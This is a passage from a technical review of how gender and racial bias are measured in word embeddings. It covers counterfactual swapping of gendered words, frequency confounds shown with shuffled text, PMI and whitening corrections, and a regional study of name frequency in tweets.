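On Gigaword, swapping names along with the other words left neither score significantly different from zero. Leaving named people unchanged did much worse than swapping everything, as the example of Tom suggests. On Wikipedia, no method in the table brought either score below 1. The score on a third test, which compares male and female first names on career and family words, barely changed until names were swapped too. Even then, it fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 on Gigaword.

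The Wikipedia scores are hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. The score for maths and arts fell only from 1.64 to 1.58, although a mirrored copy should make "he" and "she" interchangeable.

### Words that the swap misses

Text contains many signs of gender that have no counterpart to swap with, such as "breastfeed" and "uterus", which Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention. Such words can keep "nurse" close to "midwife", but they can't easily explain the scores in the table. If the swap is exact, "uterus" occurs near "he" as often as near "she", so it can't bring other words closer to one than to the other.

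Imperfect pairing is a better explanation, because it breaks the symmetry itself. "Her" is the partner of both "his" and "him". If a program always turned "her" into "him", the copy would contain no "his", and every "his" in the enlarged corpus would keep its original male context. Lu and colleagues' published list has no partner for "hers". Both tests in the table use "his" and "hers", and "hers" is the rare word that had so much influence on the New York Times scores. The list also pairs words that few writers would use in the same places, such as "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that pairing "manager" with "manageress" may even do harm, because it treats "manager" as a male word.

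Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found more errors when they ran the names method on short biographies. A woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Spinster and Mistresses", and Laura, who had been "teaching herself" to program, became an Anthony who was still "teaching herself". A classifier that they had trained to recognize gender judged that the method changed the gender of 98.7% of the biographies, but of only 75.7% of a set of online comments. (The classifier also misjudged some comments that nobody had altered.)

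In an experiment with GloVe, gender bias was still clearly measurable through first names, which had not been swapped. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, took 75 pairs of gendered words and replaced each occurrence in Wikipedia with its partner with a probability of 50%, 75% or 100%. They then ranked professions by closeness to male words and, separately, to female words. At 50%, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.80 to 0.98, so the professions had become almost neutral, much as the symmetry argument predicts. When male and female names replaced the gendered words in the rankings, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.71.

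The WEAT score for career and family words fell from 1.62 to 1.16 with 50% swapping and to 1.03 with 100% swapping. A 100% swap only makes the two words in each pair trade places, so a score based on "he" and "she" should have turned negative. It stayed positive, which suggests that it reflects the first names that are also among the test words. But accuracy on a standard set of analogies also fell, from 62% to 32%, and a full swap shouldn't affect most analogies, so the fully swapped text may have had some other fault.

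### A small remainder with a large effect size

WEAT's effect size can also stay large when little bias remains, because it is divided by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight gendered pairs in a test contribute equally to each word's lean. If a swap balances seven of them and only "his" and "hers" still differ as before, the lean of every science and arts word falls to an eighth, but the effect size stays the same.

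Chance can have a similar effect. "Physics" and "chemistry" have similar vectors, so an accidental difference between the male and female vectors shifts their gender associations in the same direction, and those of "poetry" and "dance" may well shift in the other. The two sets then separate cleanly for reasons unrelated to gender. Retraining would reveal this because the sign of the score would vary between runs. In the row where the copy swaps all listed words, all four scores are positive, but they come from only two corpora, so they are weak evidence that something systematic remains.

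Because the effect size depends so much on the spread of the scores, *The SAME score* (2022) concludes that WEAT isn't sufficient for comparing embeddings or evaluating debiasing methods. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the effect size can be zero even when individual words are biased. For example, if "physics" and "poetry" both lean male by 0.3 and "chemistry" and "dance" both lean female by 0.3, the science words and the arts words have the same average and the score is zero. So the scores don't establish that the bias is gone on Gigaword (−0.19) or that much of it is left on Wikipedia (1.05).

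Rekabsaz and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Wikipedia. They added mirrored sentences, trained skip-gram, and measured the plain difference between an occupation's closeness to female and to male words, rather than an effect size. With the full mirror image added, all ten occupations they show, five that had leaned female and five that had leaned male, fell within the range they count as unbiased, whether they used cosines or direct associations. That range is generous, since it extends to the average bias of all words in the original embedding, but the result is still in striking contrast to the score that only moved from 1.64 to 1.58.

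The effect also grew with the amount of text changed. Adding a random half of the mirrored sentences moved occupations by 0.037 on average, and adding the other half moved them by another 0.012. A larger effect from the first half would be expected from simple counting. If "nurse" occurs 30 times near "she" and 10 times near "he", adding half of the mirrored sentences makes it 35 and 25. The share near "she" falls from 75% to about 58%, which is two thirds of the way to an even split.

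Rekabsaz and colleagues used a different algorithm and different test words from Hall Maudslay's team, so the choice of measure may not explain all of the difference between their results. Still, the Wikipedia results most plausibly mean that swapping removed most of the direct association with gendered words and that the effect size hid this. Reporting the raw differences alongside the effect sizes would settle the question.

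### What happens to the clusters

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also applied Gonen and Goldberg's tests. They took the 1,000 most gendered words, reduced their vectors to two dimensions, and sorted them into two clusters. They then measured cluster purity, or how closely the clusters matched gender, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match). Substitution with names lowered purity by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609, an average fall of 49%. Giving the same names to the method that edits the vectors lowered purity by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia, so the longer word list alone doesn't explain the improvement.

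The purity scale makes the fall look larger than it is. If the errors are spread evenly over both clusters, a purity of 0.609 means about 92% of the words are still in the right cluster, and 0.420 means about 86%. Gonen and Goldberg had found similar figures, 92.5% and 85.6%, too high in the older debiased embeddings, though the comparison is rough because of the different texts and the flattening. A classifier still recovered the original lean of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia.

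A perfect swap wouldn't bring these figures down to 50% either. Swapping changes how often neutral words occur near gendered ones, but not how often neutral words occur near each other. "Nurse" and "caregiver" would still both occur near "patient", and "rookie" and "teammates" would still both occur near "season". Hall Maudslay and colleagues accept that some of this similarity should stay, because "engineer" and "car" may both have male associations, but engineers do work on cars.

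The swap changed only gendered words and names, so the fall in purity shows that part of the clustering came from them. The rest could come from stereotypes carried by other words or from ordinary subject matter. The test can't separate the two because it starts from the most gendered words in the old embedding.

Swapping also preserved meanings that should be gendered better than removing the gender direction did. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the original Gigaword embedding had an error rate of 9.3%, and the best version with the gender direction removed had one of 27.1%. The embeddings trained on swapped text made fewer errors than the original.

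### Merging "he" and "she" into one word

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) takes a more drastic approach that avoids the problem of balance. It merges each gendered pair into a single word before training, so that "he" and "she" become the same token throughout the corpus. This leaves no separate "she" for "nurse" to be close to. If stereotyped professions still form male and female clusters, the merged words can't be the cause.

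They used CBOW and the professions that crowd workers had rated as most stereotyped, of which 91 were in the vocabulary. These are the shares of professions in the right cluster, averaged over 15 runs:

| Training | Professions in the right cluster |
|---|---|
| Original text | 58.0% (± 2.8) |
| Gendered pairs merged | 59.7% (± 1.7) |
| Common first names masked | 58.4% (± 3.6) |
| Names masked, and the model trained to recognize gendered words | 51.6% (± 0.5) |

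Merging the pairs didn't reduce the clustering. Yarrabelly and colleagues infer that gender bias comes mainly from names rather than from words such as "he" and "she". Their results don't support this, because masking the names had no detectable effect either. Only the last row shows a clear fall, and it combines a change to the text with a new training objective. The new objective alone gave 57.4%.

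The bigger problem is that there was hardly any clustering to remove. The team had little computing power and trained on a small corpus. Since they counted whichever matching of clusters to genders gave the better result, even a random split of 91 words would average about 54%. The experiment started at 58%, so the figure couldn't fall much, whatever caused the clusters. The same design would be far more informative on a corpus the size of Gigaword, especially if it also merged the names.

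### Swapping pronouns while a language model trains

Retraining a large language model from scratch on swapped text takes a lot of computation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) instead repeat a short stretch of training. They take a saved copy of a partly trained model, find the documents it was trained on next, and change the relevant ones. Then they train the copy on the changed documents in the original order and compare it with the model trained on the unchanged ones. Both versions start from the same saved copy, so the edited documents are the only planned difference between them.

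For gender, Nadkarni and colleagues chose test sentences in which a model does better when a pronoun fits the stereotype of a profession. They searched the next batch of documents for those professions and swapped the gender of the pronouns there. The bias fell in models of both sizes they tried, but it didn't disappear. They take this to mean that searching for documents in which the words co-occur doesn't find everything that contributes to the bias.

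The saved copy had also been trained on a lot of ordinary text before the experiment began. Yahia and colleagues found that models learn the relative strength of stereotypes by training step 2,000, so a swap late in training has to undo associations already in place. The remaining bias may therefore come from earlier documents rather than from cues that the search missed in the edited ones.

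## Shuffling the text and changing how often "he" occurs

Swapping "he" and "she" in half of a corpus balances the contexts in which the two words appear, but it also makes them equally common. Either change could lower a bias score, but only the first concerns stereotypes. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects by shuffling the text, which destroys the contexts but leaves word frequencies unchanged.

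### Wikipedia in random order

The team used the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which came to 1.7 billion words. They measured gender with the usual eight female and eight male words, and most of the male ones are much more common:

| Female word | Occurrences | Male word | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 3,517,570 | he | 11,815,189 |
| her | 3,720,408 | his | 9,603,118 |
| hers | 5,706 | him | 1,811,552 |
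| daughter | 294,043 | son | 541,828 |
| woman | 236,954 | man | 443,881 |
| sister | 179,511 | brother | 287,544 |
| female | 282,159 | male | 181,471 |
| girl | 141,616 | boy | 124,326 |

"He" is 3.4 times as common as "she", and the male list as a whole is three times as common as the female one.

A word's bias score was its average cosine similarity with the female words minus its average cosine similarity with the male words, so a negative score meant the word leaned male. The team first sorted the words of two pretrained embeddings by frequency. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and news text, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the top 100 words leaned strongly male, and rarer words leaned slightly female. When the team trained its own GloVe and SGNS embeddings on Wikipedia, frequent words also leaned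 male.

This could reflect how English is used, if writers use common words more in passages about men. To find out, the team shuffled all the words of Wikipedia five times and trained embeddings on each shuffled version. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but makes it random whether the word lands near "he" or "she", so a measure of stereotypes should give an average score of zero.

Frequent words still leaned male in both GloVe and SGNS. The lean grew with frequency and was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Only 5% of the vocabulary is that common, but this probably includes most of the occupations that researchers test. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS. A PMI-based measure, calculated directly from the counts, leaned slightly male at all frequencies, with no clear trend.

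"Large" here means large compared with the spread of scores among words of similar frequency. As with WEAT, dividing by the spread can make a small difference look big. The team also averaged each word's score over the five shuffled versions, which raises the ratio of lean to spread because averaging cancels some of the random variation but none of the systematic lean. The experiment shows convincingly that the lean exists even when the text contains no stereotypes, but it doesn't reliably show how big the lean is in ordinary embeddings.

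### How frequency gets into the vectors

In shuffled text, every word, including "nurse", occurs near "he" 3.4 times as often as near "she". PMI corrects for this by dividing by the words' frequencies. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, but in a follow-up study, Valentini and colleagues found that frequency also affects their directions. Frequent words end up with similar vectors whatever they mean. In the GloVe embedding of ordinary Wikipedia, words of similar frequency had fairly similar vectors at every frequency level, while common and rare words had little similarity to each other.

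A simplified example shows how this produces a gender score. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and consists of a part along a frequency axis and a random part that no other word shares. The cosine of two words is then the product of their positions on the axis. Let "he" be at 0.9 and "she", which is rarer, at 0.8:

| | Position on the axis | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
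| a common word | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| a less common word | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| a rare word | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The common word leans male and the rare one leans female, although they differ only in frequency. If rare words were at 0.1 instead of −0.5, they would lean slightly male, as they do in SGNS.

The training targets may explain why such an axis appears. With five fake neighbours for every real one, SGNS fits dot products to PMI minus log 5. After shuffling, the PMI of every pair is zero apart from chance variation, so every pair's target is −1.61. Words with identical targets should get identical vectors. A word that occurs a million times gets close to this shared vector, but one that occurs 100 times has at most 2,000 neighbours in a vocabulary of 222,144 words, so its vector mostly reflects which words it happened to appear near.

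The effect is probably stronger in GloVe because GloVe ignores word pairs that never co-occur. In a corpus of this size, two words that each occur 100 times should co-occur about 0.0001 times, so almost all such pairs have a count of zero. The few that do co-occur by chance have a count between 0.1 and 1, far above what their frequencies predict. Without the thousands of zeros that would balance these counts, rare words look associated with other rare words.

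The follow-up study also tracked SGNS as it trained on shuffled text. After the first pass, rare words still had fairly similar vectors, probably because training had hardly moved them, while frequent words had received far more updates. With every further pass, frequency accounted for more of the differences between vectors. By the end, the vectors varied most along the direction that corresponded to word frequency.

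To check that this wasn't due to one particular choice of settings, the team trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 different combinations. They varied the window (2, 5 or 10 words) and whether to add the neighbour vectors to the word vectors, which gives six versions of GloVe. For SGNS and fastText they also varied the number of fake neighbours (1, 5 or 15) and whether to draw them by plain frequency or by frequency to the power 3/4, which gives 36 versions of each. For each embedding they calculated the average cosine for every combination of frequency levels and measured how much these averages differed.

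Frequency affected similarity in all 78 embeddings, and none of the settings made the effect on cosines significantly stronger or weaker. Replacing cosines with straight-line distances didn't remove it either. The effect appeared even with a single fake neighbour and plain frequencies, a combination that makes the shared SGNS target zero, so the target doesn't pull the vectors in a common direction. The shared target therefore can't be the whole explanation. The team didn't vary the length of the vectors or the number of passes, which might matter more, since the frequency axis grew with each pass.

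### Making "he" rare

The follow-up then used real text, deleting random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000. "She" fell only from 3.5 million occurrences to 3.3 million. Because the deletions were random, "he" still generally appeared with the same kinds of words as before. The team trained SGNS, GloVe and fastText on each version and compared how close 4,384 words were to "she" and to "he". The words came from the Glasgow Norms, a list of about 5,500 English words that people have rated from feminine to masculine.

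All three algorithms gave different scores when "he" became rarer, each in its own way:

| Algorithm | Frequent words | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | became more female | hardly changed |
| fastText | became more female | became more female |
| GloVe | became more female | became more male |

With fastText, every word eventually scored as female. A researcher who looked only at "nurse" might report a strong stereotype even though the average for the whole vocabulary was just as high. GloVe was the most affected, because words moved in opposite directions and their ranking changed. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" all scored as female, and more strongly so than "hostess". "Lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler", "battle" or "war".

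Deleting a sentence also deletes any "his" or "him" in it, so the text became somewhat less male. That might explain a small part of the change in "war", but it can't explain why "lioness" moved towards "he" as those sentences were removed. Rare words moved towards "he" because "he" had become rare too.

When the team made "she" rare instead, the pattern in GloVe reversed, with frequent words moving towards "he" and rare words towards "she". In SGNS, again only frequent words changed. FastText behaved differently this time, and the team had no explanation.

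The effect extends beyond gender. The team repeated the experiment with "african" and "european" and with "rich" and "poor". "European" occurs about 380,000 times in Wikipedia and "african" about 230,000 times. The team duplicated sentences containing "european" to raise its count to a million, and deleted such sentences to lower it to 100,000 and 10,000. Scores for 4,641 words shifted in much the same way as the gender scores had. A comparison of two ethnic groups can therefore change because newspapers mention one of them more often, even if they write about both in the same terms. The same concern applies to first names, since names typical of Black Americans are often rarer in text than names typical of white Americans.

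### How much of this happens in ordinary embeddings

With "he" at 10,000 occurrences, "she" is about 330 times as common, which no ordinary corpus would match. The first step, to a million occurrences, is more realistic. It makes "she" 3.4 times as common as "he", the exact reverse of the ratio in Wikipedia. However, extreme gaps do exist within the standard word lists, where "his" is nearly 1,700 times as common as "hers".

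Ordinary text also contains real associations between words, which leave frequency with a smaller share of the variation in the vectors. The frequency axis was less pronounced in the embedding of ordinary Wikipedia than in the shuffled one, though it was still the main axis. But the team found this axis in a sample with 100 words from each frequency level, while over half the words in the full vocabulary belong to the rarest level. Frequency therefore varies more in the sample than in the full vocabulary, which makes its axis look more important. In Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia vocabulary of 10,000 words, the strongest axes were broad topics instead. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) split SGNS vectors into independent components and found one, the 57th, that tracked word frequency rather than a meaning. Embeddings of real text clearly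 encode frequency, but its rank among the axes depends on the method and the choice of words.

How much the distortion matters also depends on what is being compared. If "nurse" and "engineer" are about equally common, the distortion shifts both scores by a similar amount and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It matters most when a researcher compares common words with rare ones, or takes a score of zero to mean no bias.

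Some well-known findings depend on that zero point. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, found that the most frequent words in GloVe and fastText embeddings lean male. Shuffled text, which has no male contexts, gives the same result with GloVe, so at least part of their finding may come from frequency. Frequency may also explain at least part of the male lean of evenly split occupations in the historical embeddings of Garg and colleagues. Correlations with the census are safer because they don't depend on the zero point.

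The distortion also can't easily explain why SGNS made "nurse" more female than the counts did in the study by Ethayarajh and colleagues, because any shift it causes in SGNS is towards the male side. And it appears in shuffled text, which has no association for an algorithm to strengthen.

Two recent studies suggest that the distortion doesn't overwhelm real associations. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), published in *Social Science Computer Review*, placed everyday words on a line between African and European names in three embeddings. Word frequency explained less than 17% of the variation in their positions. But when rare words replaced common ones, the average position in the Google News vectors moved from slightly nearer the European names to slightly nearer the African ones for most sets of names, as a frequency effect would predict.

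Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, tested whether human readers perceive the associations that embeddings measure. They took a news corpus, removed every mention of an ethnic group, and inserted sets of sentences that portrayed the group in different ways. Then they calculated the embedding scores and had a large sample of people read shorter versions of the same sets. The readers' perceptions agreed with the scores. This is good evidence that embeddings can pick up strong associations in real text. But the researchers had selected sentences that they expected to contain stereotypes, so the result doesn't rule out that a faint lean, such as the average lean of common words, comes from frequency alone.

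### Is a shortage of "she" a bias?

The distortion arguably measures a real bias, since Wikipedia mentions men far more often than women and might not if its editors and sources were free of sexism. The shuffling study agrees that the gap is "a type of bias in itself", but argues that counting words is enough to measure it, and that a stereotype score should describe how writers portray men and women, regardless of how often they mention them.

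That seems right for researchers who use embeddings to study a text. If a newspaper doubled its coverage of men without changing how it described anyone, a stereotype score should stay the same. It is also hard to argue that GloVe's treatment of rare words reflects women's absence, since it makes "lioness" lean towards whichever pronoun is less common. But if a developer's program uses the vectors and "war" lies closer to "he", the program may act on that association whatever its cause.

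The distortion therefore comes partly from the text and partly from the algorithm. Words occur at unequal frequencies in the text, and training turns those differences into distances that look like associations. Either equalizing the frequencies or using a method that ignores frequency would be enough to remove the distortion.

### Counting instead of training

The PMI measure that stayed nearly level in the shuffled text comes from Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. It needs no vectors. It takes the log ratio that Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated for pairs such as "man" and "woman" and extends it to whole lists. With A as the list of female words and B as the list of male words, the bias of a word w is

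PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [p(w | A) / p(w | B)]

Each p is a share of one list's neighbours, which corrects for the male words being more frequent. The score is also easier to interpret than a cosine. In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, which means it is 3.7 times as common among the neighbours of female words as among those of male words.

The measure also has a margin of error. If w occurs a times near female words and b times near male words, the 95% interval is the score plus or minus about 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b). Suppose the male words have three times as many neighbours as the female words, and "nurse" occurs 400 times near female words and 300 times near male words. The ratio is 4, and the interval runs from 3.4 to 4.6. With 40 and 30 occurrences, the interval would be 2.5 to 6.4. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that co-occurrences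 are independent, and a single article about one nurse may contain "she" dozens of times.

In the 2014 Wikipedia, the correlation between occupation scores and women's share of each job was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe. For names that both sexes use, the correlation was 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for the other two. Giving less weight to uncertain scores raised PMI's correlation to 0.79 for occupations but lowered it to 0.75 for names. With SGNS, a test that reshuffles the sixteen gendered words found a significant bias only in the two most female occupations, while the PMI test found a significant bias in most occupations.

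PMI measures only direct co-occurrence, so it misses the second-order links that an embedding captures. Valentini and colleagues advise adding synonyms and related forms to the word lists, but the researcher then has to decide in advance which words carry gender.

Rare words are the other difficulty. A word that occurs 100 times in the 2021 Wikipedia would have, by chance, about ten female words and 29 male words among its neighbours, even if every window were full. With counts that small, chance alone can double or halve the ratio. The shuffling study also had to add 0.01 to cope with counts of zero. Rekabsaz and colleagues' direct score, which they reconstructed from trained vectors, is a compromise between the two approaches. Testing it on the shuffled corpus could show whether it brings back the frequency effect.

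### Correcting the vectors

Researchers who want to keep the second-order information have to remove word frequency from the embedding or stop it from affecting the measurement. The follow-up study suggests choosing male and female words that are about equally common. Dropping the pronouns from the standard lists would reduce the ratio between the lists' total occurrences from 3:1 to 1.4:1. But pronouns make up 86% of the occurrences on the female list, so the measure would lose most of its evidence. The study also suggests duplicating documents until the two lists balance, which is hard to do for eight pairs of words at once.

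Other researchers change the vectors. A team from Salesforce and the University of Virginia corrects for regularities such as word frequency before removing the gender direction, VentureBeat reported. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, tested a method that deals with frequency during training. One part of the program learns word vectors, and another predicts from each vector whether the word is common or rare. The first part is trained to make those predictions fail.

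They applied it to about 520,000 American news articles. On liberal outlets, the WEAT score for gender was −0.15 with word2vec and 0.63 with the frequency-agnostic method. On conservative outlets, it was 0.23 and 0.76. Psychology research had led them to expect clearly more bias in the conservative articles, but the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.38 to 0.13 with the new method. These changes can't be attributed to frequency, because the word2vec vectors had almost no correlation with human judgments of word similarity, which means that embedding had learned very little, and because the new method uses a different kind of network.

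The latest correction treats frequency as part of a broader problem, which is that vectors tend to crowd into one part of the space, so even unrelated words have positive cosines. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) whiten the vectors before running WEAT. Whitening subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. If frequency is one of the axes along which the vectors vary most, whitening reduces that variation to match the other axes.

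The ten original WEATs were run on seven models, from word2vec and GloVe to GPT-2, an early language model. Of the 70 results, 12 were no longer statistically significant after whitening and 10 became significant. The effect size for the career and family test hardly changed, falling from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in the Google News vectors. The maths and arts test and the science and arts test were no longer significant in the Google News vectors. The effect size for the first racial test fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe.

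Whitening raised the GloVe vectors' correlation with human similarity judgments from 0.48 to 0.59 on a standard list of word pairs, which gives some reason to trust the corrected scores. For the Google News vectors, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, so it is less clear whether to believe their original or corrected scores. Besides the frequency axis, whitening shrinks every other strong axis, including those that carry meaning, and it enlarges weak axes that may be mostly noise. Ono and colleagues didn't try whitening on shuffled text, where a successful correction for frequency would bring the average score of common words to zero.

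## Racial bias: the same names under different algorithms and in different cities

English has no pronouns that mark race the way "he" and "she" mark gender, so the standard tests for racial bias use first names such as "Brad" and "Darnell". First names are far rarer than pronouns, and the results depend heavily on the algorithm.

### Three algorithms on the same Wikipedia

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, compared CBOW, GloVe and fastText embeddings of English Wikipedia, using the ten WEATs of Caliskan and colleagues. These are the effect sizes for nine of the tests:

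| Test | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.28 | 1.16 | −0.09 |
| Names from a résumé experiment, same word lists | −0.35 | 1.36 | −0.17 |
| Names from a résumé experiment, shorter word lists | −0.36 | 1.40 | −0.18 |
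| Male and female names, career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 0.39 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.09 | 1.17 | −0.61 |

GloVe gives a large effect on all three racial tests. CBOW and fastText give small effects in the opposite direction, none of them statistically significant. The effect on the career and family test stays near 1.8 with every algorithm.

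Chance is unlikely to explain the 1.44 gap between the GloVe and CBOW scores. If there were no real difference between the 64 names in the first racial test, the effect size would typically differ from zero by about 0.25. The measure of closeness doesn't explain the gap either, since replacing cosines with straight-line distances barely changed the fastText scores.

The gender results also vary somewhat in this comparison. The science and arts score drops to 0.39 with CBOW, which isn't significant, although the very similar test for mathematics and arts gives 1.28. But no gender test loses its effect with two of the three algorithms. Friedman and colleagues also found gender bias with all four algorithms they tried on tweets.

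Lauscher and Glavaš then kept GloVe and changed the text:

| Test | Web pages | Wikipedia | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American and African American names | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Résumé names | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Résumé names, shorter word lists | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

With GloVe, the racial scores are very similar across encyclopedia articles, web pages and tweets. On tweets they stay above 1, while the mathematics and arts score disappears. The same racial stereotype may be present in all three collections, or the two lists of names may differ in some other way that all three share, such as how common the names are.

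### What might set GloVe apart

Lauscher and Glavaš suspect that the way each algorithm prepares its text matters. Their example is fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of three to six letters. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) notes that word2vec and GloVe instead treat every word as a separate unit. "Lakisha" and "Latisha" share the fragment "isha", so fastText can learn something about one name from the other. Relying on spelling might make fastText less sensitive to the words that appear around a name.

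This can't be the main reason, because CBOW uses no fragments and has the lowest racial scores. Other kinds of text preparation could matter more. For example, converting all text to lower case makes "Jasmine" and "Ebony" on the African American list and "Heather" and "Frank" on the European American list indistinguishable from ordinary words.

Names also have other meanings that changing case would not remove. On Wikipedia, "Tyrone" often refers to an Irish county. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that language models link some first names to famous bearers, so a model continues "Donald is a" quite differently than it would with another name. A rare name's vector may come mostly from text about one celebrity. Such confusions could weaken any racial signal in Wikipedia, but they can't by themselves explain why one appears with GloVe and not with CBOW, since both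 are trained on text about the same people and places.

A better candidate explanation is how each algorithm treats word pairs that never co-occur. A name that appears a few hundred times never occurs near most of the vocabulary. GloVe ignores these absent pairs, while word2vec and fastText learn from some of them. This may be why GloVe gives rare words similar vectors, as Valentini and colleagues found, while skip-gram and fastText do so mainly for common words. If the names on the African American list are rarer than the other names, and the unpleasant words are rarer than the pleasant ones, GloVe could give those names and the unpleasant words similar vectors even if the training text contained no stereotype linking them.

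The test of young and old people's names fits this account. It pairs names like "Michelle" and "Gertrude" with pleasant and unpleasant words, and again an effect appears only with GloVe. The pleasant and unpleasant words don't explain the difference on their own, because all three algorithms give consistent results for flowers and insects.

Shuffling the text would test this account directly. If GloVe still gave the European American names a score near 1.2 after training on Wikipedia in random order, the score would not depend on how people write about anyone. Valentini and colleagues trained on shuffled text but didn't run the name tests.

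The algorithm isn't the whole explanation, though, because the Google News vectors also come from word2vec and did show the racial association when Caliskan and colleagues tested them. The Google News corpus is far larger than Wikipedia, so each name appears in more contexts, and newspapers write about different people than Wikipedia does. CBOW's null result on Wikipedia may mean that Wikipedia contains little of this association, or that the names are too rare there for CBOW to learn it.

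### Tweets from 214 American cities

How common a name is depends on who lives nearby. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used this variation to study name frequency outside the laboratory. They collected a random sample of Twitter posts from 2010 to 2014, removed retweets, and assigned the rest to metropolitan areas using coordinates or the location in the user's profile. Of 384 areas, 214 had at least 500,000 usable posts each, for a total of 1.12 billion.

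Half a million tweets is too little text for a good embedding, so the researchers first trained CBOW on a mixed sample of about a million tweets, with equal numbers from every area. They then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its tweets. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. Their anti-Black score uses the names and word lists of Caliskan and colleagues, but unlike WEAT, it does not divide the difference in closeness by the standard deviation.

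They compared the score with five measures of racial attitudes and conditions. Implicit bias is the average result of online Implicit Association Tests, and explicit bias is how much more warmly people say they feel towards white than Black Americans. Surveys supplied racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action. Residential segregation is the share of one group that would have to move for the area to have none. A coefficient of 0.23 means that an area one standard deviation higher on the embedding score is 0.23 standard deviations higher on the other measure:

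| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Poverty, education, population and region | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Share of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

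Every coefficient in the first two rows is statistically significant. But resentment, opposition to affirmative action and segregation are all lower where the embedding looks more anti-Black. A researcher who looked only at implicit and explicit bias would miss this, and would probably conclude that the embeddings detect prejudice and that the finding holds up under sensible controls.

The last row controls for the share of name occurrences in an area's tweets that come from the African American list. With this control, none of the five coefficients is significant. The share of Black residents explains over half of the variation in this share of names, so the embedding score is largely an indirect measure of how few Black people live in a place.

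This would also explain the odd signs. The implicit bias figure averages every test-taker in the area, and Black Americans on average show less preference for white faces. Areas with few Black residents therefore tend to have higher averages, regardless of their white residents' attitudes. The affirmative action figure covers only white respondents, and it has the opposite sign.

Controlling for name frequency removes about three quarters of the association with implicit bias but only about a third of the association with segregation. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 both with the ordinary controls, where it is significant, and with name frequency, where it isn't. With 214 areas, it is hard to distinguish a coefficient of 0.1 from zero. So van Loon and colleagues show that the correlations could all come from name frequency, but the evidence for segregation is weak.

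Controlling for name frequency could also remove a real effect of prejudice, since prejudiced people may write less about their Black neighbours, making Black names rarer in the text. But the number of Black residents accounts for so much of the variation that population is the simpler explanation for the shortage of Black names.

### From rare names to unpleasant words

Van Loon and colleagues attribute their result to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. Where Black names are rare, they should therefore end up closer to the negative words.

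An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the cosine of two words is the product of their positions on a frequency axis, with pleasant words at 0.6 and unpleasant words at 0.4. White names are equally common in two cities, but Black names are much rarer in the city with few Black residents:

| | Position | Cosine with pleasant words | Cosine with unpleasant words | Difference |
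|---|---|---|---|---|
| White names, both cities | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Black names, many Black residents | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Black names, few Black residents | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

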